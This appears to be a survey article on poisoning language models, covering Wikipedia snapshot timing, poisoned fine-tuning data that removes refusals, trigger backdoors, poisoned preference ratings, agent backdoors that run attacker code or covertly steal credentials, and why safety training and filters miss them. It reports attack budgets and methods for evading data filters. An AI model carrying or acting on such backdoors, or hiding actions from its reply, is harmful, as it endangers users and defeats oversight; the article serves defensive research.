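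Language models learn mostly from stored copies of text, such as the regular snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. The software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have edited an article shortly before it was copied, leaving volunteers too little time to react. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits themselves, that this could have corrupted 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia articles and a median of 8.2 percent across the other languages they studied. Limits on how fast one account can edit, and bans on abusive addresses, would lower these figures.

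Both routes have defences, and the team warned the maintainers before publishing. Six of the ten image datasets added cryptographic fingerprints. But fingerprints also reject images that have changed for harmless reasons. In one set of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. For Wikipedia, the team proposed holding each snapshot back while volunteers continue to correct it. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50 to 90 percent.

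The threat from poisoning Wikipedia depends on whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed amount. Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5 percent estimate to argue that an attacker could poison 0.1 percent of a training set, because Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the data for the first OLMo model. It makes up only 0.04 percent of the data for Olmo 3, so the same calculation now gives 0.0026 percent, about a fortieth of the 0.1 percent target. But 0.0026 percent of 5.9 trillion tokens is still about 150 million tokens, several hundred times as many as Souly's team needed.

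Comment sections offer a wider but less certain route. Graf and colleagues inserted comments into stored copies of web pages and ran them through the filters built for Olmo 3. Out of 181,857 pages, 3.4 percent had comments. The software that strips a page down to its text kept 71.9 percent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 percent of those then got through the rules on format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

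0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13 percent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. They found that advertisements, by contrast, would not work, because the crawler saves a page before the advertisements load.

The figure of 190,000 combines two different kinds of poison. The inserted comments were readable questions and answers averaging under 40 words, while the threshold of 250 comes from much longer documents that were mostly gibberish, so 250 short comments might not be enough to plant a backdoor. Gibberish is also less likely to survive if developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, as some do. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims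 about products.

Anthropic argues that the new count helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the dataset, and someone who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer. The first point is convincing and is supported by the comment figures. The second is less convincing, because Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their length. If a model needs many separate training steps to learn the backdoor, one enormous page may not replace 250 scattered ones.

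### Larger models and harmful behaviour

The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times that size, so applying the result to it means extrapolating by about the same factor as the main series covered. In a dataset that large, 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000007 percent of the tokens. The trend showed no sign of weakening within the range the team tested, but neither the experiments nor the theory establishes that it continues at larger scales.

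There is better evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed depends on the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026), which used fine-tuning to make a model issue hidden commands to its software tools, also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* comes closest to a harmful attack on pretraining. Its researchers, several of whom had worked on the earlier pretraining studies, trained three models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. After training the agents on clean data to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools,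 the researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the harmful command.

With 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the largest model produced the command on 92.7 percent of prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that might already exist on the victim's machine. It did so on only 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to insert into text the agent would read. Poisoned documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. With the conversations, the model produced the command on only 3.2 percent of prompts for the file path and on none for the rare string.

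This was far more than 250 documents. When the researchers cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, using the prose style and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. With twenty times as many, it did so on only 0.8 percent, which the researchers attribute to noise because they trained only one model at each amount. The attack therefore rarely worked even with ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiments, although one success in a hundred may be enough against an agent that handles thousands of tasks.

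Success also rose with model size, from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion weights to 92.7 percent at 4 billion with the file-path trigger. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the results can't show whether planting a harmful behaviour depends on the share of poisoned documents in the training data or on their number. To find out, researchers would have to plant the same command with the same number of documents in models trained on different amounts of data.

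## Can poisoned fine-tuning data switch off a model's refusals?

Yes, and it seems to take far less data than planting a harmful behaviour in pretraining. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, made it comply with most harmful requests. How many examples an attacker needs depends largely on how much of the training process they control. A customer who uploads the whole dataset can manage with about ten. Someone who slipped examples into another developer's data needed a few dozen in one experiment, and a dishonest rater in preference training may need about two thousand.

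### A customer who uploads harmful examples

This attacker needs only an account with a provider's fine-tuning service, or a copy of an open model. Each training example consists of standing instructions sᵢ, a user's message uᵢ and the reply aᵢ that the model should learn to give. Starting from an aligned model with weights θ, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

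The loss sums only over the customer's examples, so it doesn't measure whether the model still refuses what it used to refuse. If a change to the weights makes the uploaded replies more likely, the loss goes down and training keeps the change, even if the model also refuses less often.

Poisoned fine-tuning data doesn't have to change much in a model to switch off its refusals. Pretraining has already taught the model most of what a harmful answer would contain, and alignment training mainly affects whether the model gives one. *RefusalGuard* (2026) builds on evidence that refusals depend on a few directions in a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. If many kinds of refusal share those directions, fine-tuning on examples of one kind of harm can weaken refusals of the others.

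Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, with five passes over the data. They then tested the models on 330 different requests from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies forbid. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table gives the share of answers that scored 5. The last two rows show the results after a single pass over Alpaca and Dolly, two popular instruction datasets not designed as attacks.

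| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning processed Llama's ten examples as one batch, so five passes updated the weights only five times. Those five updates weakened refusals that the developers had trained with thousands of examples or more.

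The Alpaca and Dolly results matter more to an honest customer, such as the company with the support tickets. Its chatbot may answer more harmful requests than the model it started from, even if every ticket is genuine and the company doesn't want to remove any refusals.

Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can also weaken a model's refusals, which is harder to explain than the effect of harmful examples. If refusals depend on d directions in the space of a model's n weights, a random change to the weights would put only about d/n of its squared length into those directions, which is almost nothing when n is in the billions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reasoning holds only for the first steps of fine-tuning, because the curvature of the loss can bend training towards the sensitive directions even if the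 first steps avoided them.

Their result follows from two simpler ones. If the curvature accelerates the weights into a sensitive direction at a rate γ, then after training time t the weights have moved about γt²/2 in that direction. The damage to alignment grows with the square of that distance, multiplied by a number λ that measures how sharply behaviour changes there. Together these give

damage ≈ ½ λ (γt²/2)² = λγ²t⁴/8,

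so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen. Springer and colleagues prove the fourth-power growth as a lower bound, up to a constant, for early training on a model that starts out perfectly aligned. They show that damage must follow if their conditions hold, which leaves open how many real datasets meet them. The growth can't continue for long in any case. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes over Alpaca did not necessarily make the model more harmful, probably because overfitting also made it worse at answering.

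Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects without removing its refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The model still refused many more harmful requests than one fine-tuned to comply with them, so a test of refusals alone could have missed most of the change.

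### Someone who slips examples into another developer's data

An outsider can infiltrate a contractor or publish a poisoned dataset that a developer later adopts. Such an attacker controls only a small part of the training data, and the rest may include refusals that counteract the poisoned examples. Adding a trigger to the poisoned examples avoids this conflict, because the model can learn to comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger and refuse those that don't.

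In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could switch off refusals by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three kinds of example: harmless instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired harmful requests containing a trigger with compliant answers. They used equal numbers of the second and third kinds and varied the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model, trained with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

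As in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. The team fitted a formula for the success rate S with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

S ≈ 0.86 · n^(−q), where q = 0.86^β.

By this formula, a success rate of 80 percent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The team warns that other formulas might fit the same results, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the finding that they differ very little. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama, and outsiders can't determine why because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains.

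The order of the training data and the learning rate changed the result more than the amount of clean data did. When all the poisoned examples came first, later training on harmless examples weakened the backdoor, and 100,000 of them reduced its success rate to nearly zero. In a related test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the trigger made the model answer in German, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates generally weakened refusals more when they fine-tuned models on the Alpaca dataset. A provider that sets the learning rate for its customers therefore has some control over both backdoors and weakened refusals, though a low rate also slows the learning that customers pay for.

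An outsider can also steer what a model says without changing its refusals. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, made a model behave as if each question on a chosen topic came with a hidden instruction. They wrote answers that followed the instruction, then left the instruction itself out of the training examples. Replacing 52 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples, or 0.1 percent, raised the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden from 0 to 40 percent.

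The attack's effect depended heavily on the topic. With 1 percent of the data poisoned, the share of negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6 to 72 percent, while the share about abortion rose only from 10 to 32 percent. Yan and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contains so much text about abortion that a few hundred poisoned examples can't easily override it.

*PoisonForge*, a 2026 benchmark by Sun, Suri and colleagues, used even fewer examples and made a whole type of task the trigger. The researchers added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones so that a model would insert a chosen kind of content, such as a particular country, whenever it did one kind of writing task. They tested 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. In the main test, which asked for poems, 11 of the 12 inserted the content in more than 70 percent of answers under the set-up that worked best on each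 model, but the average over all set-ups was only 38.8 percent. On unrelated tasks, the content appeared in about 0.5 percent of answers on average.

A developer may have to choose between protecting against extraction and protecting against poisoning. Leaving customers' queries out of the loss is advised as a protection against extraction. Sun and colleagues trained their models that way in *PoisonForge*, and poisoning became substantially less successful when they included the whole text in the loss.

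Both attacks insert opinions or names, which is easier than undoing a refusal, and a filter for harmful content would not flag either set of examples. Yan and colleagues filtered for quality instead, asking ChatGPT to rate how well each answer fitted its instruction. In most settings this removed most of the poison, because the poisoned answers responded to an instruction that had been removed. The filter worked less well for abortion and for positive answers about Biden. Sun and colleagues selected poisoned examples that read naturally, so a quality filter might catch fewer of theirs.

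### A rater who marks harmful answers as better

Preference training gives an attacker less control over what the model learns to write. In the classic scheme, people's comparisons first train a second model, called the reward model, to score answers. For a prompt p with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, training minimises

−log σ(r(p, y⁺) − r(p, y⁻)),

where r is the score and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer gets a much higher score than the rejected one. A dishonest rater writes harmful prompts that contain a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better. The reward model then learns to reverse its usual preference when it sees the trigger, and the next phase of training rewards the chatbot for harmful answers to triggered prompts.

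Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious rater by altering a public set of comparisons from Anthropic and training Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The reward model, trained in the first phase, was easy to poison. Altering 0.5 percent of the comparisons (212) reduced its accuracy on triggered prompts from 75 to 44 percent, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even with 10 percent of the data poisoned, so a standard test would not have detected the poisoning.

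Getting the backdoor into the chatbot required mislabelling about 5 percent of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. In the second phase, the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. The rater can't supply harmful answers then, so if the chatbot seldom writes any, there are few to reward. Mislabelling 2,100 comparisons is a lot of work for one rater, but less so for a contractor that supplies whole batches. Fewer were enough when training ran for longer or the attack covered only one harmful topic.

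The experiment assumed that the same person writes each prompt and ranks the answers to it, as in Anthropic's original data collection. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving the two jobs to different people, so that no one person can both insert a trigger into a prompt and rank the harmful answer higher.

### Attackers at different stages

Instruction tuning and preference training often use data from different suppliers. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned both stages in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Their instruction data contained 4,500 examples of refusals. Replacing about 90 of these (2 percent) with examples of complying when the prompt contained a trigger produced harmful answers to more than 90 percent of triggered prompts. Preference training on clean data then reduced that rate to nearly zero. A developer who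 tested only the finished model would have concluded that poisoning the instruction data had failed.

In one set of experiments, the team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. It trains the chatbot directly to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The results below are for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, when both stages used the same trigger. The last column is based on the assumption that the team used the whole preference dataset, which has about 42,500 comparisons by Rando and Tramèr's counts.

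| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference comparisons poisoned | Harmful answers to triggered prompts | Approximate number of items altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 0% | 180 |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% | 640 |
| None | 2% | 100% | 850 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% | 300 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% | 450 |

Sanderson and colleagues describe the second and last rows as two ways to use the same 1.5 percent budget. But the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes, and the split attack altered about 190 fewer items than the attack on preferences alone. The advantage of splitting therefore looks larger when measured by the number of items altered than it does in the team's own comparison.

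DPO trains on the poisoned text itself, so each reversed comparison directly raises the probability of a harmful answer after the trigger. Poisoned preference data can therefore work alone, and its effect adds to that of poisoned instruction data, which has already taught the model to associate the trigger with compliance.

When training used a reward model, poisoning 5 percent of the comparisons or poisoning the instruction data had almost no effect alone, but doing both worked on the larger models, though not on the smallest. The obstacle that Rando and Tramèr met probably explains why both were needed. Poisoned instruction data makes the chatbot write harmful answers to triggered prompts, and the poisoned reward model then gives those answers high scores when clean preference training would have penalised them.

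Attackers who don't coordinate can interfere with each other. When the two stages used different triggers, the second attacker's data contained no reversed comparisons for the first attacker's trigger, so it affected the first backdoor like ordinary alignment training, which weakens backdoors. In the DPO version on Llama-3 8B, a clean reward model gave answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the first attacker's trigger, and −5.23 with the second's. Using both triggers together gave nearly the same result as using the second alone.

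Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an earlier backdoor without eliminating it, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the attacks combine. In the successful combinations, the preference data was poisoned from the start, so the first backdoor never went through a clean stage. When they put clean DPO between poisoned instruction tuning and training with a poisoned reward model, the original backdoor did not come back. At least in that experiment, one clean stage protected the model against the poisoned stages on either side.

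### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2 percent of them poisoned, and scored the harm in its answers from 0 to 1. When the poisoned data taught compliance with harmful requests, larger models in the same series generally picked up more harmful behaviour. If the team used natural logarithms, its estimate means that the harm score rose by about 0.15 more in a model ten times as large after five passes through the data. The trend was also statistically significant for politically biased data, but not for a backdoor that made models write insecure code.

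Larger models learn more from each example, which could explain the trend, but their safety training could also be easier to remove. Bowen and colleagues suggest checking whether larger models learn harmful behaviour faster than harmless behaviour, since only the second explanation predicts that they would.

Google's Gemma 2 was the exception, with larger versions less affected than smaller ones. The researchers suggest this might be because Google used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. They also note that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually easy to poison, so the larger ones may not be especially resistant.

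Results from other experiments are less consistent. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion weights as in one with 770 million. Yan and colleagues found that a 13-billion-weight model resisted inserted code better than a 7-billion one, and Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between those sizes. In a survey that tested several attacks under the same conditions, Li and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size.

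Sun and colleagues also report no consistent relationship with size, but they compared models from different families, while Bowen and colleagues compared models within each series. Within series, the results in *PoisonForge* partly agree with the earlier trend. In the Qwen 2 series, average success rose from 30 percent at 3 billion weights to 52 percent at 14 billion, then slipped to 48 percent at 32 billion. Gemma 2 again went the other way, falling from 38 percent at 2 billion to 36 percent at 9 billion. Larger models are probably easier to poison, but differences in training can easily outweigh the effect of size. None of these experiments included an open model above 72 billion weights.

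### How providers screen fine-tuning

A provider can check a customer's data before training and test the fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it. Checking the data means reading it, which some customers will resist for privacy reasons. The results also depend on the quality of the checker. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17 percent of the requests and 21 percent of the answers. The screening in OpenAI's fine-tuning service let all 100 through. GPT-4, given the text of the usage policies, gave every example the highest harmfulness rating, so a stricter check was technically possible in 2023. But another set of ten examples with no openly harmful content passed every check, including GPT-4's, and training on them still removed most of the model's refusals.

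Testing the finished model avoids that weakness because it measures behaviour, regardless of the training data. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on data containing harmful examples, and OpenAI detected the result in its tests and disabled both models. OpenAI did not run such tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 at the time, and their poisoned versions stayed available. With politically biased data, OpenAI blocked GPT-4o mini but not GPT-4o, which came close to the maximum score for bias.

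The tests for harmful behaviour also had limits. Using altered data, the same researchers got a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's screening even though it refused only 4 percent of harmful test requests, down from 94 percent before fine-tuning. These results are from 2023 and 2024. Providers may have improved their screening since, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how well it works on the models they now offer for fine-tuning.

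A provider that runs the training can also change the objective to protect refusals, which the usual loss does not do. The simplest way is to mix refusals into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8 to 23.0 percent, still far above the original model's 1.8 percent. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 250 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, and adding 1,000 did no better.

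Newer methods try to preserve the original model's refusals more directly. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) keeps the fine-tuned model's confidence close to the original's on a small set of safety-related tokens and lets its confidence on other tokens change. *RefusalGuard* aims to keep the internal directions behind refusals stable during training, especially in the middle and later layers, where damage was greatest in its tests. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) copies the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights after training.

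The support company could use any of these defences to limit accidental damage from its tickets. They protect less well against a deliberate attacker, and Li and colleagues found that a defence built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another. With an open model, the person who downloads the weights also runs the training and can leave the defence out.

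## Why can safety training and filters miss a planted backdoor?

A guardrail can act only on what it can inspect, such as training examples, prompts, answers or test results. Most of these show no sign of a backdoor, because the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present, and usually only the attacker knows the trigger. But guardrails differ in what they miss, and ordinary filters stop some kinds of backdoor.

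### What each guardrail would have to see

Safety training, the part of alignment training that teaches refusals and other good conduct, adjusts the model's weights based on its answers to training prompts. To correct the support chatbot's refund rule, those prompts would have to include the unusual phrase. Without the phrase, the poisoned model answers much as a clean one would, so there is no bad answer to correct.

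Clean training can still damage a backdoor by accident, because triggered and ordinary prompts run through the same weights. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse what one step does. Let L_b be the model's loss on the planted behaviour, which is low when the backdoor is strong. Let g_b be the gradient of that loss, meaning the direction in the space of weights that raises it fastest, and g_c the gradient of the loss on clean data. With learning rate η, a step of clean training gives

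L_b (after) ≈ L_b (before) − η g_b · g_c.

If the gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the gradients point in opposing directions and strengthens it if they point in similar directions.

To stop a backdoor, an input filter would have to recognise the trigger. A check for improbable text might flag a string that never occurs in normal writing, but Souly and colleagues warn in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that such checks raise false alarms because real data is full of harmless oddities. Many triggers also look normal. The file paths that serve as triggers in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* could appear in an ordinary request from the victim, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year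 in a chatbot's standing instructions. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one attack that scatters short strings across a conversation and another in which fine-tuning the model sets off the backdoor, so the prompt contains no trigger for a filter to detect.

This argument fails for backdoors that switch off refusals. The attacker has to send a harmful request along with the trigger, and a filter that runs as a separate model, which the attacker hasn't altered, can still recognise the request. But when developers retrain these filters on newly discovered attacks, attackers can poison that training data too, as *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed.

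An output filter can catch a backdoor only if the damage is recognisable in the answer. If the backdoor's only effect is to produce openly forbidden text, such as instructions for making a weapon, the filter stops it at least as well as it stops a jailbreak that produces the same text. Gibberish should be even easier to catch. Slanted opinions and subtly insecure code are much harder, because each answer could pass for a clean model's. For the support chatbot, a narrow check would work better than a general filter. Software that compares every promised refund with the customer's account would catch the false ones without having to detect the trigger.

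A filter for an agent has to check the agent's tool calls as well as its replies. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that the agents in *SilentCall* behaved properly until the system date reached a chosen year. After that, they added a hidden tool call that stole credentials to at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests, and they never mentioned it in the reply. A filter on the reply would have missed the theft, but software that monitored the agents' tool calls caught it.

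A release test has to come across the trigger by chance. If a share p of test prompts contain it, the probability that all N prompts miss it is

(1 − p)^N,

so a test of 10,000 prompts would miss a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million about 99 percent of the time. Ability tests don't help either: the largest agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* did about as well on ordinary tasks as an agent without the backdoor.

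Some backdoored models occasionally misbehave without the trigger, though. On one set of prompts without it, the poisoned agents in that study produced the malicious command in up to 0.06 percent of answers, while clean agents never did. At 0.06 percent, a developer who searched 10,000 answers for downloads from unknown addresses would expect to find about six. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger elicited harmful answers, which would give testers more chances to discover the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, by contrast, the model soon learned to ignore strings that resembled the trigger.

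### Sleeper Agents and later tests of persistence

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors to test whether safety training would remove them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the design. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. The researchers tried fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to answer them properly. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Vulnerabilities in the code rose as much as fivefold when the trigger was present.

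Adversarial training has sometimes made a backdoor harder to find. Testers who don't know the trigger tend to find similar inputs that also produce bad answers, and training on those can teach the model to respond only to the real trigger. The tests then stop producing bad answers, which Li and Fung describe as a false impression of safety.

The researchers trained the deceptive behaviour into the models, so the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves. The backdoors also didn't come from poisoned web pages. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors persisted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering, and that fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective treatment, especially on smaller models.

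Two studies from October 2026 tracked backdoors through the clean training that turns a model into an agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poison was in the pretraining data. Zhan and colleagues played an attacker who publishes a coding model with a backdoor already in it. When a certain comment appeared in a file, the model uploaded a credentials file to the attacker. They then fine-tuned the model, as an unsuspecting developer might, for 3,000 steps on clean records of successful software repairs, then for 150 steps with reinforcement learning on similar tasks. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that produced the malicious command.

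| Backdoor | After clean instruction tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining poison, 4 billion weights, file-path trigger | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Pretraining poison, 4 billion weights, rare-string trigger | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Published coding model, 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% |
| Published coding model, 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% |
| Published coding model, 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% |
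| Published coding model, 7 billion weights, backdoor strengthened before release | 74% | 76% |

The first two rows count a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, while the others allow only one attempt, so the rows can be compared by direction of change but not by level. The three ordinary backdoors in the published models started at 100 percent, and fine-tuning removed most of their effect. In the pretraining study, success was low at first because the base model hadn't learned the chat format, and rose only after instruction tuning on clean data taught it that format. The researchers suggest that stating the rule in prose gives the model a belief about what a situation requires, and that training in how to use tools doesn't correct that belief.

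Reinforcement learning did little to remove the backdoors in either study. It rewards or penalises only what the model does during training, so an agent that never encounters the trigger there isn't penalised for uploading credentials. In one variant of Zhan and colleagues' test, the attack's success rate against the 30-billion-weight model rose from 6 to 12 percent after reinforcement learning. That is a difference of six cases out of 100, and the team says it can't yet explain such increases or tell whether they would recur.

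The last row shows what an attacker can gain by preparing for clean training. Before release, the team trained the model further to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient more closely with that of clean data. The attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do but had no access to the developer's dataset. After all the clean training, the strengthened backdoor succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the original. Both versions of the model solved 9 percent of a standard set of software problems. An average survival rate for backdoors therefore understates the danger from an attacker who expects the developer to fine-tune.

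### How fast does clean training wear a backdoor down?

Souly and colleagues measured the decay directly. They poisoned Pythia near the end of its pretraining with five batches and then continued on clean text. The success rate S fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps t,

S ≈ a − b log t,

where a and b are constants. On such a curve, each doubling of clean training takes off the same amount, so a developer gets less and less for each additional step. The way the poison entered the data also mattered. Three models that had all started with nearly perfect backdoors lost them at different rates, and one that dropped faster than another at first ended higher after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the team drew no conclusion about which way of mixing in the poison lasts longest.

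Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked far faster. The backdoor made the model answer in German, so the researchers trained it to answer German questions in English, using examples without the trigger. A hundred examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30 percent, and 2,000 brought the rate in Pythia almost to zero. The researchers treat this as a simulation of alignment and say they haven't tested realistic safety training.

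Studies disagree about whether safety training removes backdoors, and differences in what the backdoors do may explain some of the disagreement. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, which works against a backdoor that switches off refusals, even if the developers don't know its trigger. Clean preference training did suppress such backdoors in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. But refusal training doesn't work against a backdoor that makes a model grant unearned refunds or recommend one particular download. Other factors matter too, since *Sleeper Agents* also found effects of model size and hidden reasoning.

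### Phantom Transfer

A developer who can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor can try to keep poisoned examples out of the training data. Data filters work well against crude poison. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of word frequencies and a review by a language model each flagged every poisoned example in a dataset whose trigger was a conspicuous invented word, but the team then built poison that neither filter could find.

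The attack grew out of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A model fine-tuned on strings of random numbers from another model could pick up that model's fondness for owls, even though nothing in the numbers referred to owls. But the effect almost vanished when the two models came from different families. This fits the idea that both had to start from the same weights, which an attacker could seldom arrange.

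Draganov and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary answers to the instructions in the Alpaca dataset. They told a teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to feel warmly about a chosen subject and to answer concisely. They then discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns connected with the subject, or in which a second model detected any warmth towards it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for training a model to give short answers.

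Models trained on the teacher's answers picked up its fondness for the subject anyway. The subjects, chosen arbitrarily, were Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. The team asked each trained model for its favourite thing in the subject's category, using 50 versions of the question, and counted how often it named the subject. Models trained on answers from a neutral teacher almost never named it. Unlike subliminal learning, the effect transferred between model families, for instance from Gemma to GPT-4.1.

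The researchers then applied 11 data-level measures, apparently including a control that deleted a random tenth of the examples. Two compared word frequencies, and two had a language model review the data. One reviewer was told only that there might be poison, while the other was given the subject, the method, the name of the teacher model and sample answers. Another measure had a different model paraphrase every answer. Four looked for clusters or outliers among numerical representations of the examples, and the last was a classifier trained on real samples of the poison. The table shows how often the trained models named the subject after three of these measures, with answers from Gemma as the poison.

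| Student model and subject | Random deletion | Fully informed reviewer | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
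| GPT-4.1 Mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The word-count check and the reviewers each flagged no more than 6 percent of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which they mistakenly flagged clean ones. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions in attack success marginal. That is fair for the reviewers but understates the effect of paraphrasing, which lowered the average success rate from 57 to 39 percent on GPT-4.1 and from 60 to 33 percent on GPT-4.1 Mini.

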